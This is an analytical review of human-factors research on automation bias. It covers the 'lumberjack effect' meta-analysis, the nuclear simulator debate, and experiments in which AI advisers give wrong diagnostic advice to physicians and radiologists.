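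In the best-known experiment of this type, pilots had to respond to simulated ice on an aircraft's wing or tailplane. Both can cause a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, gave nine pilots a status display, nine a command display and nine no aid. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, add that the 27 commercial pilots each flew twenty landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time, and pilots could notice when it was wrong because the simulator reproduced the shaking they would feel in each case.

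Unaided pilots stalled in 30% of cases. Pilots with an aid stalled in 18% of cases when it was accurate and 89% when it was inaccurate. These figures combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder report that inaccurate information was especially harmful on command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

The figures permit a rough calculation that a buyer of such an aid would want. If the aid is right with probability *r*, the expected share of stalls is

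18% × *r* + 89% × (1 − *r*).

At the experiment's 70% reliability, this comes to about 39%, which is worse than having no aid. The aid breaks even when it is right about 83% of the time. This estimate assumes that the percentages apply to the same mix of approaches and that pilots would treat a more reliable aid the same way. The second assumption is doubtful because pilots who rarely saw the aid fail might follow its bad advice even more often, which would raise the break-even point.

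Bragg and colleagues still see a use for command displays. A pilot who is about to stall may need an immediate instruction, even though it may be wrong. They prefer a status display if there is time to think or if the wrong action would be disastrous.

Bragg and colleagues write that the status display gave the location of the ice and the command display gave the recommended response, but Manzey and colleagues describe the command display as giving both. If it gave only the response, the pilots who used it had less to compare with what they felt through the controls, and some of the harm may have come from the missing diagnosis rather than from the recommendation.

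Manzey and colleagues found no such difference between aids in their experiment. Before the breakdown, each aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the fourteen unaided students identified that fault correctly. Six of the fourteen students whose aid only diagnosed faults accepted the wrong diagnosis, as did seven of those whose aid also recommended actions and five of those whose aid also carried them out. Groups of fourteen are too small to rule out a real difference, but the number of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not rise steadily with the amount of automation.

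The task explains this only in part, if at all. Once a student had accepted the diagnosis that a certain valve was blocked, the repair to order was obvious, so the aid's diagnosis had in practice already determined the decision. But telling a pilot which surface is iced also largely determines the response, and the type of display did matter in that task.

The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. Of the eighteen who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped part of the check. The other eleven had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was mistaken. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had with earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some of them discounted the contradictory readings and others looked without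 taking them in. In Endsley's terms, they failed to comprehend data that had been in front of them. A hospital could not detect this kind of error by logging which screens an anaesthetist opened before she accepted a dose.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Single experiments of this size can't settle much. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined eighteen of them in a meta-analysis to test the conventional wisdom that more automation improves performance while everything works but makes it worse when the automation fails. They named this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall.

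The studies differed widely in their tasks and measures, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks, ordering the conditions within each study by degree of automation. The ranking was consistent because none of the eighteen studies compared a higher level at an earlier stage with a lower level at a later one. Without such a comparison, the meta-analysis can't help a hospital choose between a display that filters heavily and an adviser that shows all its data.

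They then ranked the same conditions by performance, workload or awareness. If a study reported a statistically significant difference between two conditions, the conditions got different ranks. If not, they tied. Kendall's tau (*τ*) measures how well two rankings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. To compute it, one takes every pair of conditions and asks whether the more automated one ranks higher or lower on the outcome:

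*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N* × (*N* − *T*)).

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *C* the number in which the more automated condition ranks higher, *D* the number in which it ranks lower, and *T* the number of ties on the outcome.

The breakdown in the life-support experiment makes a short example. There were three aids and so three pairs. The aid that diagnosed and the aid that recommended tied. The aid that acted left its users worse off than either, which makes two pairs in which more automation went with a lower rank. So

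*τ* = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −2 / 2.45 ≈ −0.82.

Onnasch and colleagues calculated a tau for each outcome in each study, averaged the taus for each outcome across studies, and tested whether each average differed from zero in the direction they expected.

| Outcome | Studies | Average *τ* |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
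| Secondary task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Secondary task after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The positive value for routine performance has the strongest support. Twelve of the sixteen studies found an improvement with more automation, three found no relationship and one found a decline. The loss after breakdowns is based on nine studies, five of which had negative values. Comparisons within studies support the lumberjack effect better than the average does. Eight studies have values for both routine and failure performance. The failure value is lower in seven of them, and both values are zero in the eighth.

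The evidence that automation reduces workload is weaker. The published *p*-value is 0.056, but the published *t* value of −1.28, from twelve studies, corresponds to about 0.11 in a one-tailed test. The meta-analysis also records workload as rising steeply with automation in Endsley and Kaber's experiment (*τ* = +0.80), whereas the abstract of the paper on that experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, reports lower workload when the computer did the selecting. If the positive sign is a coding mistake, the average *τ* should be about −0.38, and the evidence for reduced workload is stronger than it looks.

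The average for awareness is only just significant, and it is harder to interpret because Onnasch and colleagues counted errors such as following wrong advice as measures of awareness, along with SAGAT scores and self-ratings. This raises Flach's worry about circularity again. If following bad advice counts as low awareness, low awareness can't also explain why people followed it.

The method of ranking also affects the life-support experiment's awareness value of −0.71. The formula gives this value, as −3 / √(6 × 3), if the unaided group ranks above three aided groups that tie with one another. On that reading, the value reflects only the difference between having an aid and having none. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a similar experiment in 2011 with two of the three aids and no group that was unaided throughout. People again followed wrong diagnoses equally often with either aid,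 but the awareness value is zero.

Onnasch and colleagues found no level of automation in their combined data that gave the benefits without the drawbacks, although earlier work, including that of Endsley and Kiris, had recommended medium levels for this purpose. Each step up in automation seemed to improve routine performance somewhat but add some risk in a breakdown. They concluded that a designer has to decide which matters more for the job at hand.

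### The boundary between analysis and action selection

The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues is best known for its more specific claim that the harm is most likely when automation moves from analysing information to selecting an action. Six of the eighteen studies compared systems on either side of that boundary. Onnasch and colleagues reported that the average tau in those six was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, compared with +0.51 and −0.34 for all the studies.

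An attractive explanation for the claim is that people better remember things they produced themselves, so someone who chooses her own actions may stay more aware of the situation and be readier to take over. If true, the claim would also be very useful to regulators and designers, because it would distinguish displays that present information from systems that recommend actions.

The values for the individual studies support it much less. Besides the experiments already described, the six studies include one by Cummings and Mitchell on operators who each controlled several unmanned aircraft.

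| Study | Routine performance | After a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury (1990) | +0.71 | – |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | +1.00 | – |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | 0 | – |
| Rovira and colleagues (2007) | +0.84 | – |
| Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Manzey and colleagues (2012) | +0.91 | −0.82 |

Only two of the six studies have data on breakdowns. Their average is −0.91, which must differ from the published −0.90 only because of rounding. The routine values average +0.74 rather than the published +0.68, and the published account doesn't explain the difference. Both studies come from the same Berlin laboratory, used the same simulated life-support system and recruited engineering students.

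Neither experiment shows a loss when automation extends from analysis to selection. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students whose aid had recommended actions did as well after it broke down as those whose aid had only diagnosed faults. Students did worse only when the aid had also carried out the actions. The 2011 experiment compared the diagnostic aid with the aid that acted, but didn't test the one that only recommended actions, so it can't show which of the two steps caused the loss. It also tested its 32 students both by day and at night, after more than twenty hours awake. The group whose aid had acted had more trouble returning to manual control at night.

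These two studies may suggest that people cope worse with breakdowns when the machine carries out actions than when it only selects them. That would make sense, because students who had to carry out each recommendation themselves got practice at controlling the oxygen. It also agrees with Endsley and Kaber's finding that people recovered badly when the computer had been implementing the actions. This is fairly reassuring about breakdowns of a recommender, since an anaesthetist who sets the pump herself after reading the advice (level 4) keeps some manual skill that she might lose if the machine delivered every dose.

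The claimed boundary has better support when the aid gives wrong advice. Crocoll and Coury, Rovira and colleagues, and Sarter and Schroeder all found that errors did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it gave information. None of those results entered the −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues defined failure performance as doing the task by hand after a complete breakdown. From these three studies they used only data on what happened when the automation worked, plus secondary-task and workload data from Rovira and colleagues. The number that people quote about recommenders therefore leaves out the evidence that most directly concerns them. But in the life-support experiment, error rates were equal for all three aids, so the boundary is plausible for wrong advice but not established.

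### Significance in place of size

A tau of −1 may describe a small effect. The 2011 experiment compared two aids, which gives only one pair of conditions, so tau can only be −1, 0 or +1, and a significant difference of any size produces −1 or +1. The weak loss that Manzey and colleagues reported became −0.82 in the same way. A large loss would become 0 if the study had too few participants for it to reach significance.

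Averaging doesn't solve this problem, because every study counts equally whatever its size. A tau of −0.34 means that performance after a breakdown tends to be worse at higher degrees of automation, but it doesn't show whether it is worse by two seconds or by twenty. Onnasch and colleagues wrote that the choice of automation should weigh its benefits against the harm a failure would cause multiplied by the probability of a failure. The stall rates from the icing study give a rough measure of that harm, which the averages can't provide, so one experiment that reports percentages may help a designer more than the summary of eighteen.

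Onnasch and colleagues sorted results into significant and non-significant because few of the original studies reported effect sizes, and requiring them would have meant discarding many of the eighteen. They acknowledged that this made their analysis less precise and might have led them to underestimate some trends. They also looked for conditions that might reduce the lumberjack effect, such as clearer displays or fewer competing tasks. They found none, but with so few studies they were reluctant to conclude that good displays don't help. None of the studies exposed participants to automation failures in training, so the averages may be too pessimistic for workplaces that do.

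In an experiment that was still unpublished at the time of the meta-analysis, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm with automation of different stages, in routine conditions and when something unusual happened. This study has the maximum possible value in the meta-analysis for routine performance, reduced workload and loss of awareness. Without it, the average for awareness weakens from −0.29 to −0.22 and is no longer close to significant. A general law should not depend that much on one study in eleven.

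Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, meta-analyzed studies of cars that do part of the driving. They describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers' workload moved away from a desirable level, while others found it much the same as in manual driving. These cars act rather than just advise, so they are only loosely comparable to a recommender. Still, the mixed findings are another reason not to assume that more automation always means less work.

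Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with air traffic controllers, the only one of the nine breakdown studies to use professionals, has a value of zero. More studies with students might not help predict what happens in a control room. Jamieson and Skraaning share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, not just in degree. If that is right, another experiment with moving boxes would not improve those predictions.

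## Simulator studies with professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning were well placed to check whether results from student experiments hold for experts. For years, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway had put nuclear operators through simulated faults in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a control room and the behaviour of the plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they used one of these experiments to test the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps while it works but does harm when it fails.

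### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

Nuclear operators follow written procedures step by step. A computerised procedure system shows the steps on a screen and may also carry out some of them. Eight licensed three-person crews worked with such a system at four levels of automation, the lowest being manual.

In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief valves. One stuck open, and the procedure system could not continue because the plant was not in the right state for the next step. To solve this, the crew had to close a second valve, the block valve. The experimenters then introduced another problem, such as a leak in the turbine hall, and finally an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Each of these events made the faulty valve a problem again, and a crew that was slow to close the block valve risked a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.

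The researchers measured how fast and how well the crews responded, and how heavy their workload was. To measure awareness, they asked the operators after the scenario to rate the importance of eight plant readings from 1 to 6. They counted how often the operators agreed with experts who had rated the same readings in advance.

Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect on workload or on how crews handled a stuck valve.

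Jamieson and Skraaning describe the rise in awareness as a steady trend that explains 30% of the variation in scores (*p* = 0.01). Their conference slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), seem to cover the same experiment and make the evidence look weaker. The test in the slides for any difference among the four conditions gives *p* = 0.05. The *F* value beside it corresponds to about 11% of the variation, although the slide also prints 30%. A test for a steady trend can give a stronger result than a test for any difference, which may explain part of the gap.

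### Five objections and the response

Wickens, Onnasch and a third author of the original meta-analysis, with their colleague Angelina Sebok, raised five objections to the experiment in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Jamieson and Skraaning answered them in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. The two sides have continued to argue about the experiment since.

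The most important objection is that the failure was in the valve rather than the procedure system. Wickens and colleagues would have wanted the system to disappear suddenly, suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical condition, because an aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a fault in the plant. Endsley largely agreed with the other four objections but rejected this one because in many real accidents the automation works as built and something it depends on goes wrong.

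She has a point, since the crews did reach a step where the system could not continue. But the system never gave them bad advice, so the experiment can show something about how operators carry on when an aid stops working, but almost nothing about whether they would notice a wrong recommendation. Jamieson and Skraaning had earlier classified the result differently. A summary table in their slides lists the crews' performance under routine work and leaves the column for a return to manual control empty.

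The second objection is to the measure of awareness, because an operator may know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. Endsley added that a questionnaire given at the end of a scenario can reflect what people worked out only after they needed to know it.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that process control has no properly validated measure of awareness, and that freezing the simulator might have disturbed the work. They also complained of a double standard, because the meta-analysis had freely accepted indirect measures of awareness. That complaint is fair, since the meta-analysis even counted following wrong advice as a sign of low awareness. Their own measure, agreement with experts about which readings matter, is useful, but it is closer to knowledge of the plant than to awareness of its current state. The finding that awareness rose is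 therefore too weak to count against the lumberjack effect.

The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect better. As automation increased, they reported worse cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying in the loop. According to the slides, the degree of automation explained 41% of the variation in the cooperation ratings and 20% in the ratings of difficulty staying in the loop. Wickens and colleagues asked why anyone would collect such ratings and then give them so little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the operators may have disliked an unfamiliar system or given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

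Either explanation is possible, and people are poor judges of their own awareness. But experienced operators may also have sensed that they had little capacity left for a worse emergency. If a plant got these ratings in a trial, it would not have evidence that its crews perform worse, but it would have good reason to run a harder scenario before buying the system.

Eight crews is also a very small sample. In a simple comparison of two conditions, it gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, and a smaller one could still matter in a reactor. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that their tests of speed and performance may have been too weak. They added comparable data from two more scenarios, which they calculated raised the power to 94%, and still found no effect (*p* = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for performance). This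 makes the absence of a large effect fairly believable for this task, though a range of plausible effect sizes would be more useful to a designer than the two *p*-values.

The last objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance. Such a measure isn't needed to test whether people do worse after a failure, and the meta-analysis itself averaged failure results separately. But without one, the experiment can't rule out that the more automated versions of the system made little difference to normal work, in which case their small effect when the valve stuck would be unsurprising.

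These points rest on a disagreement about what kind of claim the lumberjack effect is. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction, which a few good counterexamples can undermine. Endsley treats it as a statement about probabilities, so she expects some studies not to show it. The meta-analysis supports her reading, since several of its own studies found no loss after a breakdown. But a tendency with unknown exceptions is little help to designers, and the nuclear experiment gives them a reason to test their own systems before assuming they will follow the average.

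### Other nuclear simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe two further studies with similar results. In a French simulator study in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. Judging by the statistics, there were only six participants, who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. One slide describes them as mostly engineers, while the summary table lists them as licensed operators.

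In 2009, operators at Halden supervised automation that took a plant from a cold start to half power and required their help when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop, using awareness scores, performance, video, interviews and a button that an expert pressed while watching. They identified 17 probable cases and had experts examine each one. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance did not occur. However, the operators had never worked with such automation, and skill loss from long reliance on a system could hardly develop during an experiment.

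Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite result on awareness in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*. They simulated a burst tube in a steam generator and compared procedures on paper, procedures copied to a screen, and a computerised version that also displayed the readings needed for each step. They froze each run once and asked SAGAT questions. Overall awareness was 16.5 percentage points lower with the computerised version than with paper. Perception and projection fell, but comprehension did not. Workload fell too, and performance was best with the computerised version.

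The participants were twenty students of nuclear engineering and related subjects with no experience of running a plant, though the paper often calls them operators, so it can't settle the dispute about experts. Its explanation for the lost awareness is still useful to anyone designing a recommender. With the relevant readings collected on one screen, the students apparently paid less attention to the other three screens. A propofol adviser that displays the two readings it uses might likewise lead its users to pay less attention to the suction bottle.

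### Signallers, controllers and surgeons

Rail signallers decide which route each train takes through a junction and which train goes first. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson studied six signallers on a simulator of the area they controlled every day. Each had at least five years' experience at a large London signal box. The signallers set every route by hand, used fixed routes that repeated automatically, or supervised a system that chose routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. After fifteen minutes of normal running, a researcher announced that a busy platform had closed, and the signaller had to manage the disruption for another fifteen minutes.

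| | By hand | Fixed routes | Full route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |

The signallers had less work and performed better at higher levels of automation. Their workload rose most steeply at the highest level, when they suddenly had to take part again, but it stayed lower than at the other levels. They spent far longer passively watching the screens with fully automated route setting than when they worked by hand.

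These results support the favourable half of the lumberjack effect among professionals, but provide less evidence about the other half. The route-setting system could not be relied on to handle a closed platform, so the signallers had to block routes to stop it sending trains there. But they had been told about the closure, whereas an anaesthetist whose adviser has no data on blood loss is not told about the gap. The simulator also gave one performance score for the whole half-hour, so the score can't show how well the signallers did during the disruption alone. Balfe and colleagues didn't measure awareness because they knew of no validated way to do so in signalling.

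In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman tested twenty experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. According to Balfe and colleagues, the aid improved performance only when it identified every conflict. When it was unreliable, the controllers tended to do better without it, though the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.14). Jamieson and Skraaning's table of professional studies has a zero in every column for this experiment, so neither the benefit nor the possible harm appears there.

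Luz, Mueller and colleagues, in *Automation in Surgery*, tested a surgical navigation system that stops the drill when it comes too close to a nerve, a blood vessel or another structure that the surgeon must not damage. Fourteen advanced medical students and new doctors removed bone from behind the ear of an artificial skull, once with the system and once without it. Three injured a large vein without the system, and none did with it. With so few injuries, this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.25 in an exact test).

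The operation took 100 minutes with the system, compared with 64 without. The participants rated their workload higher with the system, mainly because of frustration, although their heart rates were lower. Luz and colleagues attribute the frustration to stops unrelated to safety, such as when the camera lost sight of the instrument. The participants could not easily find out why the drill had stopped without looking up from the microscope. In a fuller 2011 analysis of the experiment, Manzey and colleagues also reported lower situation awareness with the system.

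Seven experienced surgeons later did a similar operation. They too produced better results with less physical strain but took longer. Neither experiment made the automatic stop fail, so neither tested whether a surgeon who had come to rely on it would notice.

The icing study by Sarter and Schroeder bears most directly on recommenders of all the experiments with professionals, because its pilots stalled far more often when the aid gave wrong advice than when they had no aid. Jamieson and Skraaning include this study in their table of realistic work, but they record only the benefit in routine conditions. The table has no column for wrong advice because it follows the meta-analysis in treating failure as a return to manual control, and this makes the professional evidence look more reassuring than it is.

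### What counts as automation failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly, which makes it unclear which failures can test a prediction. Most experiments stage a sudden, unexplained loss of a function. In aircraft accidents, by contrast, automation may work exactly as designed but receive false sensor data or meet conditions its designers did not foresee. Skraaning and Jamieson call these *systemic* failures and distinguish them from simple breakdowns and from designs that mislead the user, for example through a hidden mode of operation.

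The propofol adviser shows how much depends on the definition.

| What goes wrong | Example | What could alert the anaesthetist |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser stops | The screen goes blank | The blank screen |
| The patient gets worse and the adviser responds correctly | The patient has had too much propofol, and the adviser recommends less | The patient's condition and the advice |
| The adviser gets false data | A loose electrode distorts the index of brain activity | The quality of the signal, if she can see it |
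| The case is outside the adviser's design | The patient is bleeding, and the adviser has no data on blood loss | The suction bottle |

The advice can mislead the operator only in the last two cases. Most of the breakdown experiments in the meta-analysis resemble the first case, and the stuck valve falls between the first and the second. If a researcher counts all four as failures and averages the results, good performance with a blank screen can hide poor performance with false data. Counting only the first would tell her nothing about how operators handle wrong recommendations, however many experts she recruits.

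This also weakens the objection that the procedure system never failed. Wickens and colleagues said that a proper test could include wrong suggestions, but the meta-analysis they were defending measured failure performance only in complete breakdowns. By their broader definition, the meta-analysis tested at most half of the effect.

The journal published fifteen commentaries on Skraaning and Jamieson's article, many of which tried to extend or replace its classification. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw prefers to focus on what the display shows the crew, since automation can perform as designed and still leave pilots with a false picture. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) offered a complementary classification and noted that operators regard any loss of support or wrong behaviour as a failure,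 whatever the technical cause. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke placed failures in a larger system of people and machines.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, pointed out that the concept of automation failure becomes less useful as the system's boundaries widen, and favoured allowing several definitions. That seems right as long as each experimenter says which one she is using. Skraaning and Jamieson worry that nobody will be able to test predictions about automation failure if every bad outcome involving a machine counts as one.

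Endsley objected that they had no evidence that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. They accepted this and said they were studying systemic failures in nuclear simulators. Their finer distinctions need such evidence, but there is already some evidence that people respond differently to an aid that stops than to one that gives wrong advice. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students whose aid recommended repairs managed well after it broke down, yet half of them had accepted its one wrong diagnosis.

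Experiments on systemic failures remain rare. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving for one of the commentaries and found only two that staged such a failure. These failures are also hard to repeat with the same people, because those who have just caught one wrong recommendation will be looking for the next. In the Halden experiment, every crew faced a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so it stopped being a surprise. The task had not become routine, however, since Jamieson and Skraaning report that crews varied substantially in whether they discovered the solution and when they applied it.

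A hospital studying how its anaesthetists react to an unexpected error can therefore get only about one clean observation from each of them. Suppose 18 of 20 catch the error with one version of the adviser, and 12 of another 20 catch it with a second version. That difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.065), and few hospitals could spare forty anaesthetists for the test.

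## Experiments in which AI advises experts

Researchers who study advice from modern AI systems usually use short cases instead of long simulated emergencies, so that each expert provides many observations. A doctor may judge forty heart sounds or sixty mammograms and receive wrong advice on some of them. The wrong advice looks the same as the right advice, as it would in a hospital. Most participants do similar work in their jobs.

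### A heart-sound adviser that gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify forty recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

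The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

All the advice in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' 58% accuracy means that they rejected 58% of it. They would have scored zero if they had always followed the system, so they were clearly using their own judgement. But random guessing would have scored about 50%, and they would probably have done better without the system. Half of the physicians classified each sound before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not change significantly over the four blocks. From the second block on, the physicians' accuracy with advice was below this baseline.

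In the first block, by contrast, they would have scored higher by always agreeing with the system, which was right 90% of the time. To score only 81%, they must have rejected about 10% to 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of its wrong ones they caught.

The physicians who judged first could change their answers after seeing the advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected this procedure to make them better at overriding errors, but in the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice before hearing the sound. There were only two possible answers and all the advice was wrong, so a physician who switched to agree with the system always changed a right answer to a wrong one.

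Judging before seeing the AI's suggestion did not help in this study, but the evidence that it does harm is weak. The two groups' scores changed differently over the four blocks (*p* = 0.037), but comparing their scores in the last block alone gives *p* ≈ 0.09. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study with the opposite result, in which clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion first.

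The judge-first group also became less confident in their unaided answers, though these were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system's advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the system. If that is right, a physician can judge the patient correctly and still fail to catch the system's mistakes, because she takes each disagreement as a sign that she is wrong.

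A simple calculation suggests why so few noticed the decline. Suppose a physician classifies 75% of the sounds correctly on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the system's. She would disagree with about 3 of the first 10 recommendations, 4.5 of the second 10, 5 of the third and 7.5 of the last. The difference between the second and third blocks is too small to notice. She could notice the jump in the last block, but only if she kept some kind of count, and nobody told her after each recording whether she or the system had been right.

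Tiredness is unlikely to explain the falling scores, because unaided accuracy did not decline. But 18 of the 48 participants classed as physicians were final-year medical students, and only about one in nine participants worked in cardiology. The participants also had no patient to examine, and few real systems drop from 90% accuracy to zero within forty cases. Because the mismatched pictures appeared with the worst advice, the study can't separate their effects.

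In the four-stage model, classifying a sound is information analysis. But the physicians' whole task was to choose a label, so the advice also worked as a single suggestion (level 4). Both groups rank the same on both scales, even though only one group judged the sound before receiving the advice, because the scales don't account for when advice arrives.

### Right advice, wrong advice and none

In 2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, had already found a much larger effect of wrong advice on radiologists reading X-ray images of the breast. It compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. According to a later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were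 all correct, which established the product's credibility, and twelve of the other forty were wrong.

This design can overstate the harm from wrong advice because it compares wrong advice with right advice. Right advice probably raises a radiologist's score above what she would achieve alone, which makes the drop look larger. Measuring the harm requires a condition in which radiologists work without AI.

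*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, includes an experiment in which AI advised expert mammogram readers. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The system missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something in a healthy breast in another 14. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results.

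In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery), and some marks were false alarms. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people who interpret X-rays, including students, gave an answer before and after seeing the AI's verdict and a map of the image areas it was based on.

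The last study in the table, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnose six written cases in the summer of 2025. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed twenty hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

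A dash in the table means that there is no comparable figure.

| Study | What the AI supplied | Stage and level | Measure | Right advice | Wrong advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | "Normal" or "abnormal" | Analysis; level 4 | Correct labels | 81% (nine in ten right) | 58% | Above 58% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | A category of suspicion | Analysis; level 4 | Correct ratings | 80% | 20% | – |
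| The same, very experienced readers | | | | 82% | 46% | – |
| Taib and colleagues, missed cancers | Marks on the image | Acquisition and analysis; no suggested action | Cancers found | – | 39% | 71% |
| The same, false alarms | | | Healthy cases cleared | – | 39% | 21% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers | Marks on the scan | Acquisition and analysis; no suggested action | Scans with a false alarm rated unremarkable | – | 23% | 63% |
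| The same, very experienced readers | | | | – | 63% | 63% |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | A verdict and a map | Analysis; level 4 | Change in accuracy | +13.4 points | −4.8 points | Starting point |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | A diagnosis, on request | Analysis; level 4 | Correct main diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% (half wrong) | – |

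A wrong recommendation does more harm than the difference between the language-model groups suggests, because half of the recommendations in the "wrong" group were right. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they gave the correct main diagnosis in about 62% of the altered ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). The loss on a case with bad advice would then be nearly 30 points. Training in AI did not prevent this loss, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. It also can't show how the physicians would have done without AI.

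The mammography results by Taib and colleagues are ambiguous evidence of automation bias. Readers found far fewer cancers when the system had left them unmarked, which is consistent with that bias, but they also cleared more healthy women when the system had raised a false alarm. One explanation is that readers can examine a mark and dismiss it, but have nothing specific to check when an image is unmarked. A simpler one is that readers recalled fewer women for further tests when they worked with the system, whatever it showed. They would then find fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing whether readers also recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the system had marked correctly.

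The X-ray study is the most favourable to AI advice. Correct advice raised scores by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered them by 4.8, so the gains and losses balance when the advice is right about 26% of the time (4.8 / 18.2). For the students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, this break-even point was about 42%. In the icing experiment with pilots, it was 83%. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who received advice that was right 60% of the time scored below their unaided baseline.

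Part of this spread may come from how the errors arise. When researchers plant errors, many fall on cases that the expert would have got right. A real system may err mostly on hard cases that the expert would often have got wrong too, so its bad advice would do less harm. A hospital therefore can't take a break-even point from someone else's experiment. It has to know which cases its own software gets wrong and how well its staff do on those cases without it.

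Experts also do not always defer more to a machine than to a colleague. Many breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read after an AI system with second readers who read after a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms in the first reading.

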